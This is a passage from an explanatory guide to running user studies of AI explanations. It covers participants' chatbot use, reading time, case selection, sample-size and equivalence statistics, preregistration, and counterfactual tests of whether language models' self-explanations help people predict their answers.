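- **Text detectors.** Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors easily spot naive use of AI but do little better than chance when an agent plays a particular person. Combining several traces of how respondents behave worked better.
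- **Live sessions.** Rilla and colleagues consider supervised video calls the most reliable option, but they take far more staff time.

Excluding the fastest participants doesn't solve the problem of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else.

AI-written answers can bias a test of explanations in either direction. Suppose the explanation raises people's accuracy by *d* percentage points and a chatbot's by *g*, and that a share *q* of the answers in each group comes from a chatbot. The measured gain is then

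(1 − *q*)*d* + *qg*.

If *d* is 10 and *q* is 0.16, the measured gain falls to 8.4 points when the explanation doesn't improve the chatbot's score. If the chatbot's score rises by 40 points, because it can apply a long written rule without getting tired, the measured gain rises to 14.8 points. People would then seem to have learned almost 50% more from the letter than they did.

### Reading time

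Participants may not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Those who were shown one spent less than five seconds on it in 44.8% of cases. Inside one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

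Participants may still have been trying. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestion, and people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues conclude that people may read an explanation closely only when the suggestion surprises them.

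To log reading time, the experimenter can put the explanation on its own page and record when it appears and when the participant moves on, subtracting any time spent in another browser tab. The result is an upper limit on reading time, since it measures how long the text was on screen. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word letter takes 15 seconds, so someone who moves on after three seconds hasn't read it all. The median is more informative than the mean, because a few people step away for several minutes. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the mean time for the final choice was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9.

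An experimenter can force people to read by locking the "next" button for 20 seconds or asking a question after every letter. The test then measures what an attentive reader can learn from the letter, but the bank can't make its customers read attentively. To test the letter in ordinary use, the experimenter should let people skim and save comprehension questions until after the last case. People who skimmed must stay in the analysis. Otherwise, the experimenter would be comparing the more careful readers in one group with everyone in the other.

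### Selecting the cases

Someone who reads the explanations before picking cases will tend to pick cases with good explanations. Writing down a rule and letting a computer draw the cases before anyone reads the letters is safer. For example, the bank could sort last year's applications into correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals, and draw five at random from each group. Wrong refusals are hard to identify because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It could ask experienced officers to review a sample of refusals, and should then report that "wrong" means wrong in the officers' opinion.

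Equal numbers of cases that the system gets right and wrong suit forward simulation, where participants could otherwise score well by giving the true answer. In a test of real decisions, the share of errors should be closer to what users will meet, because people who see the system fail half the time will soon stop following its advice. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a test would need hundreds of cases to include enough errors, so experimenters usually include more errors than users would meet. They should report how many they included.

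The order also matters, because an early mistake by the AI may make people distrust everything that follows. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people about the fat content of 24 meals and simulated an AI that was wrong about six of them. The errors came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, three in each half of the test, while the meals at those positions varied.

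Participants who can solve a case from their own knowledge don't need the explanation. Invented topics, such as the alien diets in Lage and colleagues' experiments, avoid this but make the task less realistic. When the task was to predict the AI's decision, Buçinca and colleagues told everyone the true fat content of the food, so that knowing about food gave nobody an advantage. The experimenter can't give participants the answer when they have to make the decision themselves, but can record their judgment before they see the AI's, as Spillner and colleagues did. This shows which cases people could already solve, but it also makes them commit to an opinion they might not otherwise have formed.

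A pilot helps set how difficult the task should be. Spillner and colleagues chose their task after people in a laboratory had solved just under 70% of the cases, and they limited their AI to 11 correct suggestions out of 15. The people and the AI were therefore each wrong often enough for the researchers to study what happened when the two disagreed.

### Prediction or real decisions

Buçinca and colleagues ran their experiment in two versions to test whether an easy task can stand in for the real one. In the prediction version, which 183 people completed, participants saw a plate of food and an explanation and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision version, other participants saw the AI's recommendation and judged for themselves whether the plate's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. Each version used two types of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar,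 and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients. Yet the decision-makers recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates. A developer who relied on the decision-makers' ratings would have chosen the lists, which were less helpful for spotting errors.

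Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to attend to the AI, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it. This is plausible, but the versions also differed in that the explanations in the decision version revealed the recommendation, and only the prediction version gave the true fat content. The reversal was also in trust and preference, so it is stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against measuring how accurately people predict.

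Defenders of prediction tasks reply that simple tasks isolate understanding. Baer and colleagues accept that success at prediction may not carry over to decisions, but call such success a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting where prior knowledge is useless. *CoAX* (2026) also treats understanding the AI's predictions as a prerequisite for working with it effectively.

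But an explanation of a single case, like Cora's letter, can be useful without helping people predict other cases. For example, if the AI lists bacon among the ingredients of a beetroot salad, anyone can see the mistake.

Neither success at prediction nor confidence guarantees better decisions. The machine learning researchers Chen and Talwalkar describe a study with professional fraud analysts in which none of three popular explanation methods improved decisions compared with showing the model's prediction alone. In another study, participants matched papers to suitable reviewers. Those who saw highlights from explanation methods made significantly worse matches than those who didn't, even though most of them found the highlights helpful.

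The task should therefore match the claim the experimenter wants to make. If the bank wants to say that applicants understand how its model treats them, a prediction task is enough. If it wants to say that explanations help officers make better loans, officers have to decide on loans and be free to ignore the explanation.

| Reader | Use of the explanation | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Deciding whether to apply again | Choose which of several changed applications the bank would approve |
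| Loan officer | Accepting or overriding a recommendation | Decide on applications whose outcome the bank knows |
| Auditor | Looking for unfair treatment | Predict decisions for pairs of applicants who differ in one detail |

Fraud analysts had to take time out of their working day for the study, and loan officers would too. Chen and Talwalkar suggest using cheaper studies to narrow the options before testing the best ones on real users. The bank could compare four drafts of an explanation in a prediction task with members of the public, then test the best one on loan officers.

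A few officers could also think aloud as they make decisions, which may reveal why they ignore or misread an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that thinking aloud may make people put in more effort than usual, so the bank should keep these sessions separate from the accuracy test.

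## Setting the sample size and analysing the answers

A test can miss a real benefit if it has too few participants, or show a false one if the answers are analysed carelessly. An experiment by Baer and colleagues illustrates both problems. They wanted to know how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops helping people predict an AI system's decisions.

The researchers showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B, though there was no AI. Each curve was a random line plus either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that took up 15% of its length. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the one that decided the class. One group saw heatmaps that marked the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted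 area covered that stretch. The heatmaps showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to identify the class themselves.

Participants predicted the class of 20 training curves, seeing the AI's answer after each. They then predicted the class of 20 test curves without feedback. Their score was the share of test curves they predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50% on average.

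### How many people are needed

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much scores vary between people. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups' averages is SD × √(2/*n*). The measured difference will typically be about this far from the true one.

Baer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction. At the 5% level, such a test gives a significant result if the measured difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is *d*. For that, *d* has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold:

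*d* = (1.645 + 0.842) × SD × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² SD² / *d*².

The researchers had to guess the SD before collecting any data. They assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which gives an SD of 0.60/√12 = 0.173. To detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points, they needed

*n* = 2 × 6.18 × 0.173² / 0.086² ≈ 50 people per group.

| Difference to detect | People per group if SD = 0.173 | People per group if SD = 0.237 |
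|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 148 | 278 |
| 8.6 points | 50 | 94 |
| 10 points | 37 | 70 |
| 15 points | 17 | 31 |

Halving the difference the test must detect quadruples the number of people needed. A two-tailed test, which looks for changes in both directions, needs about 27% more people than a one-tailed test, because 1.96 replaces 1.645 in the formula. The bank should use a two-tailed test for its letters, since it would want to know if the letters made people's predictions worse.

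Baer and colleagues thought their guess at the SD was cautious, but the SD was 0.237 in the group with fully correct heatmaps and 0.179 in the 85% group. The standard error of the difference between these groups was therefore 4.2 points instead of the planned 3.5, and the power to detect a difference of 8.6 points fell from 80% to about 66%. Restoring 80% power would have required about 74 people per group.

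The spread was large because the correct heatmaps helped some people a lot and others hardly at all. This could happen with any explanation that contains a trick some people see and others miss. If half of a group scores 50% and the other half 100%, the SD is 0.25, so 0.25 is a safer guess for the SD in such a test.

Many experimenters choose a sample size without first deciding what difference matters to them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of credit-scoring explanations, and *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, both based their sample sizes on a conventional "medium" effect. With two groups, this means a difference of half an SD, which is 8.7 points if the SD is 0.173 and 12.5 points if it is 0.25. The bank might well care about a gain of eight points, which a test planned around a medium effect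 could easily miss.

The formula gives the number of people needed in the analysis, so experimenters should recruit more if they expect to exclude some. The policing study needed 179 people and recruited 209, of whom 180 remained after the attention checks.

### What a non-significant result means

| Overlap of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 0.237 |
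| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 0.179 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 0.131 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 0.125 |

The drop from 100% to 85% overlap was not significant (*p* = .059), but this does not show that small errors in an explanation do no harm. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The small errors may have had no effect or may have removed most of what people learned from the heatmaps. If the SDs had been as planned, the same drop would have been significant.

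Researchers often read "not significant" as "no effect". Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the result as a sign that there is no effect, while only 4% to 8% openly consider that the study may have missed an effect. Their count is strict because it includes milder statements such as "the groups were similar", and they chose the most revealing statement when an article had several.

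Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, make this mistake. They asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker, with advice from an AI. The explanations came as a bar chart, a list of rules or a paragraph. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three formats (*p* = .47), and the researchers concluded that all three were equally effective. They had planned to detect a difference of a fifth of an SD, which here is about six points in the success rate, and calculated that they needed 62 people per group. The formula above gives about 390 per group for a two-tailed comparison of two formats. With their 71 people per group, such a comparison would detect a difference of this size only about 22% of the time, so one format could well be better than the others.

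### Non-inferiority tests

To show that a loss is small, the experimenter first has to define "small". Baer and colleagues chose a margin of ten points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. A non-inferiority test assumes that the true loss is at least this large and checks whether the data are strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. For the 85% group, the measured loss was 6.6 points. This was only 3.4 points, or 0.8 standard errors, below the margin, so the test could not rule out a loss of ten points (*p* = .206).

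Pairing this with an ordinary test for a difference gives four possible verdicts:

| | Loss of 10 points ruled out | Loss of 10 points not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant loss** | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| **No significant loss** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The researchers had planned five comparisons:

| Comparison | Loss in points (95% interval) | *p* for any loss | *p* for a loss under 10 points | Verdict |
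|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | 6.6 (−1.7 to 14.8) | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | 14.6 (7.0 to 22.2) | .0001 | .886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 100% | 16.5 (9.0 to 24.0) | < .0001 | .956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% with 85% | 8.1 (1.9 to 14.2) | .006 | .267 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 70% | 1.9 (−3.2 to 7.0) | .232 | .001 | No meaningful difference |

"Meaningful reduction" means that there was a loss and that it could be ten points or more. To show that a loss exceeds ten points, the whole interval would have to lie above ten, and none of these comparisons met that condition. The drop from 85% to 70% overlap, for example, could be as small as two points.

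The conclusion from the last comparison is weak for a different reason. The 70% group was already close to guessing, so a further loss of ten points would have taken the 55% group to about 44%, well below chance. The test was therefore very likely to rule out such a loss, however bad the heatmaps were. Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold below which further errors make no difference. That may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it, because the 70% group had learned so little that scores had almost no room to fall.

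The bank could use a non-inferiority test to find out whether it can shorten its letter without making it much less informative. To show that two letters are about equally good, it would need an equivalence test, which must rule out a meaningful difference in both directions. According to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, two groups count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins. They recommend stating the margins prominently and justifying them, for example by identifying the smallest result that would change what people do. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also bases the margins on the smallest effect that would be worthwhile.

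By that standard, a ten-point margin is generous for the curves. People scored only 19 points above chance even with perfect heatmaps, so an explanation could provide half that benefit and still pass.

### What the averages hid

The average of 69% in the group with fully correct heatmaps is a poor guide to individual scores. In that group, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of doing. Many of the others scored close to 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

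A bank comparing two explanatory letters could find that both produce the same average score, even though one might help every applicant a little while the other helps a third of them a lot and the rest not at all. Experimenters should therefore plot each person's score and report how many people did clearly better than chance.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heatmaps, only 12 described the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Perhaps some had learned to link the shape under the heatmap to a class without working out the rule, or knew the rule but couldn't put it into words. Naming the rule was better evidence of being able to use it, since 12 of the 14 people shown correct heatmaps who named it predicted well. With 85% overlap, however, only eight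 of the 17 who named it predicted well.

Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps (.28 to .43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group hardly did better than guessing.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If everyone guessed on 20 curves, luck alone would produce an SD of 0.11, and the SD in the 55% group was 0.125. Most of the differences between people's scores in that group were therefore luck, which no rating could predict. The 85% group is better evidence against ratings. Its scores varied more and some people predicted well, but most of the correlations were still close to zero.

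### Many answers from each person

The 51 people with fully correct heatmaps gave 20 test answers each, or 1,020 in total. Someone who has spotted the rule will get most of their 20 answers right, and someone who hasn't will get about half right. After ten answers from the same person, the next ten add little new information, so the 1,020 answers provide less evidence than 1,020 independent answers would.

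Treating the answers as independent would give the group's average a standard error of

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,020) ≈ 1.4 points.

Using one score per person gives

0.237 / √51 ≈ 3.3 points.

The 1,020 answers contain only about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the researchers had treated every answer as independent, they would have found *p* ≈ .001 instead of .059 for the comparison between 100% and 85% overlap, and reported strong evidence of a loss.

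They avoided this by calculating one score per person and comparing the groups with Welch's *t*-test, which allows the groups to have different SDs. This method is often good enough and is hard to get wrong.

### Many answers to each case

Even after each person's answers are averaged, a result may depend on which cases were chosen. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) illustrates this with invented data. Ten 18-year-olds and ten 75-year-olds rate the attractiveness of ten young faces from 1 to 7. The younger group's average is 3.89 and the older group's is 3.30, a significant difference when the analysis uses one average per person (*p* = .029). But about half of the difference comes from a single face, which the younger group rates 4.8 and the older group 1.8. With other faces, the difference might disappear. Comparing the groups'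 averages face by face raises *p* to .106, and allowing for variation between both people and faces raises it to .144.

In the same way, if the bank tests its letters on ten applications, the whole benefit may come from one unusually helpful letter.

A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of variation at once. For right and wrong answers, it can take this form:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁*E*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*E*ᵢ

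Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* answers case *j* correctly, and *E*ᵢ is 1 if the person saw explanations and 0 otherwise. The term *u*ᵢ reflects how good the person is at the task, and *v*ⱼ how easy the case is. The term *w*ⱼ reflects how much more or less the explanation helps on this case than on average. The model treats the people and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much *u*, *v* and *w* vary. The main result is β₁, the effect of the explanation for a typical person and case. For example, if a typical person would answer a typical case correctly 62% of the time without explanations, a β₁ of 0.36 means that explanations raise this to 70%.

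A simpler calculation in percentage points shows why the number of cases matters. Suppose each group has *N* people, who all answer the same *K* cases. The standard error of the explanation's average effect is then

√(2σₚ²/*N* + σ_w²/*K* + 2σₑ²/(*NK*)),

where σₚ is the SD of people's ability, σ_w is the SD of the explanation's effect across cases, and σₑ is the random variation in a single answer. Let these be 12, 20 and 45 points.

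| People per group | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 40 | 4.2 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely helps, because the result still depends on the same ten cases. Adding 30 cases helps much more. If the experimenter ignored the variation between cases, the standard error in the first row would be 3.7 points, half the correct figure.

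Each participant needs to see only some of the cases. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people gave 14,789 answers about 678 texts, so each person saw only about 12. Half of the texts were written by AI. The study's statistical model allowed the effect of the explanations to differ between AI-written and human-written texts, because some explanations in a pilot had seemed to favour the answer "human". This is sensible, since explanations that push people towards one answer will make them more accurate on some cases and less accurate on others.

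Few studies have this many cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed measures with people's ratings, using 25 or 30 explanations from each dataset. With so few explanations, the study could reliably detect only correlations of at least .5, regardless of how many people rated them.

Using a mixed-effects model doesn't guarantee that the results apply to new cases. In *Explanation Navigator*, people who had been able to ask a chatbot about one type of explanation later answered 76.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 49.3% for those who had seen only the explanation and a short note. The model included differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of questions, but not differences in how much the chatbot helped on questions of the same kind. The difference between the groups is large and probably real, but all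 ten questions were about the same two applicants, so the study can't show how much it would vary with others.

Mixed-effects models involve more decisions than a *t*-test, and with few cases they can't estimate the variation between cases well. The experimenter can make the simple comparison of people's scores the main analysis and use a mixed-effects model as a check. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment on political hostility, did this with 6,178 choices by 608 people. If the two analyses give different results, the experimenter should look for a few cases whose results differ from the rest.

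### Testing several things at once

If an explanation has no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level still have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one false positive.

The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% limit by the number of tests. Baer and colleagues made no correction, because they considered each of their five comparisons a separate question. This may be too relaxed, since they then combined the answers into a single conclusion about a threshold. But all three significant losses would have remained significant after correction, because their *p*-values were below .01, the corrected limit for five comparisons.

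The need to correct for multiple tests depends on how the experimenter will use the results. If the bank would adopt a new letter when any one of six measures improved, it should correct for six tests, or it will often adopt useless letters. It needs no correction if it would adopt the letter only when all six improved, because a single false alarm would not be enough on its own to get the letter adopted. When possible, the experimenter should choose one main measure and treat the others as background.

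Ratings need the same care, because questionnaires make it easy to run many tests. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) treated its eight questionnaire items as one family of tests.

### Exclusions

Losing even a few people from one group can make two equal groups look different. Suppose two groups of 50 would both average 65% if everyone finished. In the group that sees the explanation, the five weakest people, who would have averaged 45%, find it tiring and quit. The remaining 45 average 67.2%, so the explanation seems to help by about two points.

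Before assigning anyone to a group, Baer and colleagues screened out people who failed a comprehension check twice. They also fixed their other exclusion rules in advance, and these excluded nobody. They reported replacing two people who withdrew from the 55% group. An experimenter who loses more people should report how many were lost from each group, and compare the groups both with and without the excluded people whose answers are available.

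### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated public plan of the study, posted before the researchers collect data. In its plan, the bank might commit to recruiting 100 loan applicants per group, using the share of 20 decisions each applicant predicts correctly as the main measure, and comparing the groups with a two-tailed Welch's *t*-test at the 5% level. The bank should also set the margin for any non-inferiority test and the rules for excluding people.

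The plan should specify when recruitment will stop. A researcher who gets *p* = .059 will be tempted to add 20 people and test again. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%, and additional tests raise it further.

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that preregistration lets reviewers tell predictions from explanations devised after seeing the results. It notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and that researchers who have tried it generally recommend it, although it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Reviewers also need the materials, data and code to check the work. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies and found that most were not reproducible.

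Researchers can still explore their data. Baer and colleagues preregistered accuracy as their main measure but labelled their findings about participants' ratings and the rules they described as exploratory. For example, they split the participants who saw fully correct heatmaps at a score of 80% and found that ratings were related to accuracy only among the better predictors. Because the two subgroups had only 23 and 28 people, this finding should be treated as an idea to test in another experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends presenting all results from studies that were not preregistered as exploratory or preliminary.

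When a plan turns out to be wrong, it is better to depart from it openly than to follow it. Murphy and colleagues list five departures from theirs. For instance, they had intended only to count the articles that misread a non-significant result, but later realised they needed a statistical model to draw conclusions about psychology articles in general. Readers can compare the plan with the paper and judge whether each change was reasonable.

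## Testing explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. The model writes it the same way it writes any other text, and the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the answer. A self-explanation can come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a post-hoc explanation.

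People can often predict a language model's answer without its explanation because they know the right answer themselves. Most could predict that a good model will say penguins can't fly, for example, whereas few could guess a bank's lending rules. A self-explanation also usually covers a single answer, so it may reveal little about unrelated cases. Researchers therefore tend to ask people what the model would answer if the question were slightly different (counterfactual simulation) rather than test them on entirely new cases (forward simulation).

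### Counterfactual simulation step by step

1. The experimenter asks the model a question and records its answer and explanation.
2. The experimenter writes several changed versions of the question and puts each to the model in a new conversation, so that its first answer can't influence the others.
3. Two randomly assigned groups see the original question and the model's answer. One group also sees the explanation.
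4. Both groups predict the model's answer to each changed question.
5. The experimenter compares how many predictions were correct in each group.

Suppose the bank describes Cora's application to a language model and asks whether to approve it. The model answers "no" and explains that Cora will be 60 by the time she has repaid the loan, when her income may fall because she retires. The experimenter could change the application in these ways:

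| Change | Likely guess without the explanation | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for $14,400 instead of $14,318 | No | No |
| She is 35 instead of 57 | Could be either | Yes |
| She asks for $1,400 | Yes | No |
| She repays over 24 months instead of 36 | Could be either | Unclear |

The first change makes a bad question because everyone will predict another refusal, so the explanation can't improve their predictions. The last change also makes a bad question, because Cora would be 59 when she finished paying, and people can't tell from the explanation whether that is young enough.

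Changing her age makes a good question because someone who has read the explanation should expect an approval, while someone who has seen only the refusal can't tell whether the problem was her age, the amount or something else. If the model refuses the 35-year-old too, the explanation has misled its readers, which will show in their wrong predictions. The $1,400 request is a useful second question because the explanation implies "yes" for one question and "no" for the other. If the model behaves as the explanation implies, a participant who always repeats the model's first answer will get only one of the two right.

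### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this method to free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no" when asked.

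The researchers scored explanations in two ways. Let *C* be the set of changed questions for which readers can infer an answer from the explanation. Precision is the share of these on which the reader's inference *h*(*x*′) matches the model's answer *f*(*x*′):

precision = (number of *x*′ in *C* with *h*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*′)) / (number of *x*′ in *C*).

If readers can infer an answer to seven of ten changed questions, and the model gives that answer to five of them, precision is 5/7, or 71%. Generality measures how varied the questions in *C* are:

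generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*.

One measure of similarity is the share of words that two questions have in common. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. Readers could learn very little from an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question, even if it has high precision.

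Online workers had to pass an exam to take part, and three of them judged each changed question. They disagreed about what counts as an inference. Given an explanation that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80, some thought they could infer how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation mentions neither turtles nor sharks. Chen and colleagues told workers to ask whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using common sense to fill gaps. Even so, the workers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.50.

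On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about .02), although people agreed moderately with each other about plausibility.

As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect very bad explanations. But no group made predictions without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the ordinary explanations helped, because people might have predicted the answers just as well from common sense.

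Yes-or-no questions are simple to score, but nobody could predict a news summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead tests whether the model's output contains particular pieces of information that the explanation led the reader to expect.

### Hong and Roth's test with people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and most used language models regularly. The test had 50 items from the same collection of general knowledge questions, each with seven changed questions. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted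 whether GPT-4 would answer the changed question "yes" or "no", and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer also shown.

For three of the seven changed questions, the researchers asked a language model to write any follow-up whose answer it could confidently guess. They based the other four on a theory of how people communicate. For these, they had GPT-4 alter an assumption behind the question, added a background fact, replaced a key word with a related one, or swapped a word for a weaker or stronger one, such as "all" for "some".

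| Changed question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Altered assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Related word | 76% | 80% |
| Weaker or stronger word | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With 100 questions of each type, the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a gain this small could easily be due to chance. For example, if 52 predictions changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong, the net gain of 14 would be only about 1.5 standard errors (14/√90), even if the predictions were independent.

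But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations may have increased people's confidence in their predictions of GPT-4 far more than the accuracy of those predictions.

Participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the changed question. When the change introduced a condition the explanation didn't cover, they remained unsure. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

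As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, everyone first made predictions without explanations, so the gain could have come from practice. The fixed order could also have hidden a benefit if people were reluctant to change their first guess.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Before seeing any explanation, participants predicted 82% of answers correctly when only a word such as "all" had changed, but 36% when an assumption had changed, which is worse than tossing a coin. Explanations can't improve predictions much on the easy questions, and the hard questions may be hard because the explanation doesn't determine their answers.

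One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered "no" because Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and the game would probably damage them. The changed question was whether you could use the Oscars if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the first objection but not the second, so even a careful reader has to guess how GPT-4 would answer.

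The benefit also depends on who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth ran a larger version of the test with two language models instead of people as judges. When the changed question included an added fact, GPT-4's chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 60.3% to 81.8%. The stronger judge, which could already predict most of the answers, improved only from 82.2% to 83.2%.

The judges, unlike the people, could reply that they couldn't guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. With GPT-4's chains of thought and the questions written by GPT-3.5, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 65.9%. But the share of questions it attempted rose from 44% to 77%, while its accuracy on those rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from attempting more questions. If an experimenter lets participants decline to answer, the report should give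 both the share of questions they attempted and their accuracy on those questions.

Judges also tend to anchor on the model's first answer, predicting that the model will repeat it. Explanations generally reduced this tendency. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its post-hoc explanations made judges 24 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict the same answer on the three types of follow-up question that language models had written freely, but made almost no difference on questions with an altered assumption.

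People may anchor on the model's first answer too. The instructions for the human study even suggested that the model would probably give the same answer to two very similar questions. This rule is sensible, and it predicts correctly whenever the model repeats its answer. To keep the rule from determining the measured accuracy, an experimenter can choose changed questions so that the model's answer stays the same for half of them and changes for the other half, then report accuracy separately for each half.

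### Evidence from newer models

Hong and Roth's participants predicted the behavior of a model from 2023. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but used language models instead of people to make the predictions. (Tests with people are hard to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* points out.) The tasks included deciding from a short description whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave.

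For the changed questions, the researchers used real records that differed from the original in at most two details. Randomly inserted words or unrestricted edits can produce unrealistic cases, such as patients whose medical details contradict each other. If a question differs too much from the original, it tests something other than the explanation. For example, a model may explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also has to know what weight it would give for the dollar bill.

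Mayne and colleagues expressed the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (*A*ₑ − *A*꜀) / (1 − *A*꜀),

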